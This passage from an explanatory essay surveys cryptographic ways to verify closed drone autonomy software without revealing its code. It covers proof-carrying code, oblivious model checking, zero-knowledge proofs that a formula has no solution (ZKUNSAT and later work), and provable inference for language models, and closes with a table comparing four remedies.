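Cryptography could reduce the need to trust an inspector, because the buyer can check a proof directly. George Necula and Peter Lee took an early step in this direction in 1996 with proof-carrying code. The vendor supplies the program together with a formal proof that it obeys a rule, such as never using memory outside its own area. A small checker on the buyer's computer derives from the program what must be proved, then checks each step of the proof. The vendor does the hard work of finding the proof, and the buyer has to trust only the checker and the rule.

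The checker examines the same program that the computer will run, so the vendor can't supply a proof about a different one. But the buyer needs the machine code, and the proof may contain explanations of how that code works. The vendor doesn't have to hand over its source code, but the method does little to stop a determined reader from working out how the program operates.

In *Privacy Preserving CTL Model Checking through Oblivious Graph Algorithms* (2020), Samuel Judson and colleagues proposed a way for a vendor and a regulator to check a system without seeing each other's input. The vendor enters a model and the regulator enters a property, both in encrypted form. Their computers run the model checker together, and both sides learn the result.

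Even when the model is encrypted, an ordinary search reveals its structure through the order in which it looks things up. If the search opens three entries after one state and 36 after another, an observer learns how many next states each has. An oblivious algorithm follows the same sequence of accesses whatever the data are. *Data-Oblivious Graph Algorithms in Outsourced External Memory* (Goodrich and Simons, 2014) presents such algorithms for customers who store data on a server they don't fully trust.

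The secrecy makes the search slower. An ordinary search of the drone's model takes at most about 3 million steps (84,000 × 36). A simple oblivious search, which treats every pair of states alike, examines about 7 billion encrypted entries in each round.

Zero-knowledge proofs convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else about it. Ning Luo and colleagues used them in 2022 for formulas that have no solution, like the one a bounded model checker produces if the drone can't enter the zone within k steps. Suppose a tiny version consists of four clauses:

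1. The drone enters the zone.
2. The drone doesn't enter the zone, or it flies east.
3. The drone doesn't fly east, or it doesn't land.
4. The drone lands.

Each step of a resolution proof combines two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, and keeps what remains of both. Clauses 1 and 2 give "the drone flies east". Together with clause 3, this gives "the drone doesn't land". Clause 4 contradicts that, so combining them leaves the empty clause, which shows that no flight satisfies all four clauses.

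Luo and colleagues' protocol, ZKUNSAT, lets a vendor demonstrate such a proof without showing it:

1. The vendor commits to every clause. A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the buyer can't read and the vendor can't alter.
2. For each step of the proof, the vendor shows that one sealed clause follows from two others, without revealing which ones.
3. The vendor shows that the last envelope contains the empty clause.

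The protocol represents each clause as a polynomial with one root for each statement in the clause. A valid step corresponds to an equation between polynomials, which the two parties can check at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so if there are 2<sup>61</sup> points to choose from, a false equation passes with probability at most about 1 in 23 quadrillion.

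The buyer learns the length of the proof and the size of its largest clause. The main practical limit is memory. In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) ran ZKUNSAT on 510 proofs for problems from a 2002 solver competition. With 32 GB of memory, it certified 220 and ran out of memory on the other 290. Modern solvers write many resolution steps as one chain, but ZKUNSAT has to split each chain and commit to every intermediate clause. Checking whole chains raised the number certified to 281 but revealed the length of each chain. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore pad short chains and divide long ones so that all have the same length. With chains of length 16, they certified roughly 356 proofs, about 62 per cent more than ZKUNSAT. Solvers now handle much larger problems than those of 2002.

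*Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) extends the technique to formulas with "for every" and "there is", which can express that the drone has a safe response to every gust. Evan Laufer and colleagues did something similar in 2024 for theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

### Tying the proof to the program

Whether the buyer knows the formula matters a great deal for a closed drone. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe ZKUNSAT with a formula that both sides know, while *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* describes the formula as private. A formula the buyer knows reveals the rules of the autonomy, and only the route to the contradiction stays secret. If the formula is private, the vendor could use one that describes a different drone, such as one that never takes off, and a valid proof would not establish anything about the drone for sale. The encrypted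 model in Judson and colleagues' method could also describe a different drone.

To close this gap, the vendor would have to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the program and then prove, still in zero knowledge, that the formula correctly represents the program with that fingerprint. The buyer would also need evidence that the drone is running this program. A security chip can calculate the fingerprint when the program starts and sign it, but then the buyer has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

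Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype for proving a language model's computation. The provider commits to a model, then proves for each reply that this model produced it, without revealing the weights. An evaluator could use these proofs to confirm that the public is getting the model the evaluator tested.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives performance figures for a model with 400 billion weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. For a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), the proof is about 19 MB, and the customer's computer takes 17 seconds to check it. The proofs require about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as normal operation, or 94 times at the heaviest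 load tested.

At the reported 110 tokens per second, producing and checking one such proof takes about 26 seconds. That is fast for a model of this size but too slow to control a drone, which flies 260 metres in that time at 10 metres per second. An investigator could still use proofs made after the landing to confirm which model had chosen the route.

FlashProve's developers proved the protocol secure in Lean, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The protocol works with a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to switch to the whole-number version or accept a looser check. A proof that a particular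 model chose the drone's route also doesn't show that the route is safe.

The four remedies rely on different parties and can support one another, as when a monitor checks a vendor's contract:

| Remedy | Who sees the code | What the proof or inspection establishes | What the buyer still has to trust | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | Only the vendor | The machine stays within set limits, whatever the autonomy commands | Sensors, physics, the monitor and its connection to the motors | In service on aircraft |
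| Contracts | Only the vendor | The system meets its specification if every component keeps its promise | The vendor's guarantee, unless a monitor checks it | Research projects on real aircraft |
| Confidential inspection | Selected outsiders | Anything from a formal proof to an expert's judgement | The inspector, and the vendor's word that the product runs the same code | Toyota's software in 2010; AI companies since 2026, with restrictions |
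| Cryptographic proof | Only the vendor (with proof-carrying code, the buyer has the machine code) | A formula has no solution, or a particular model gave a reply | The link between the formula, the program and the machine | Prototypes |
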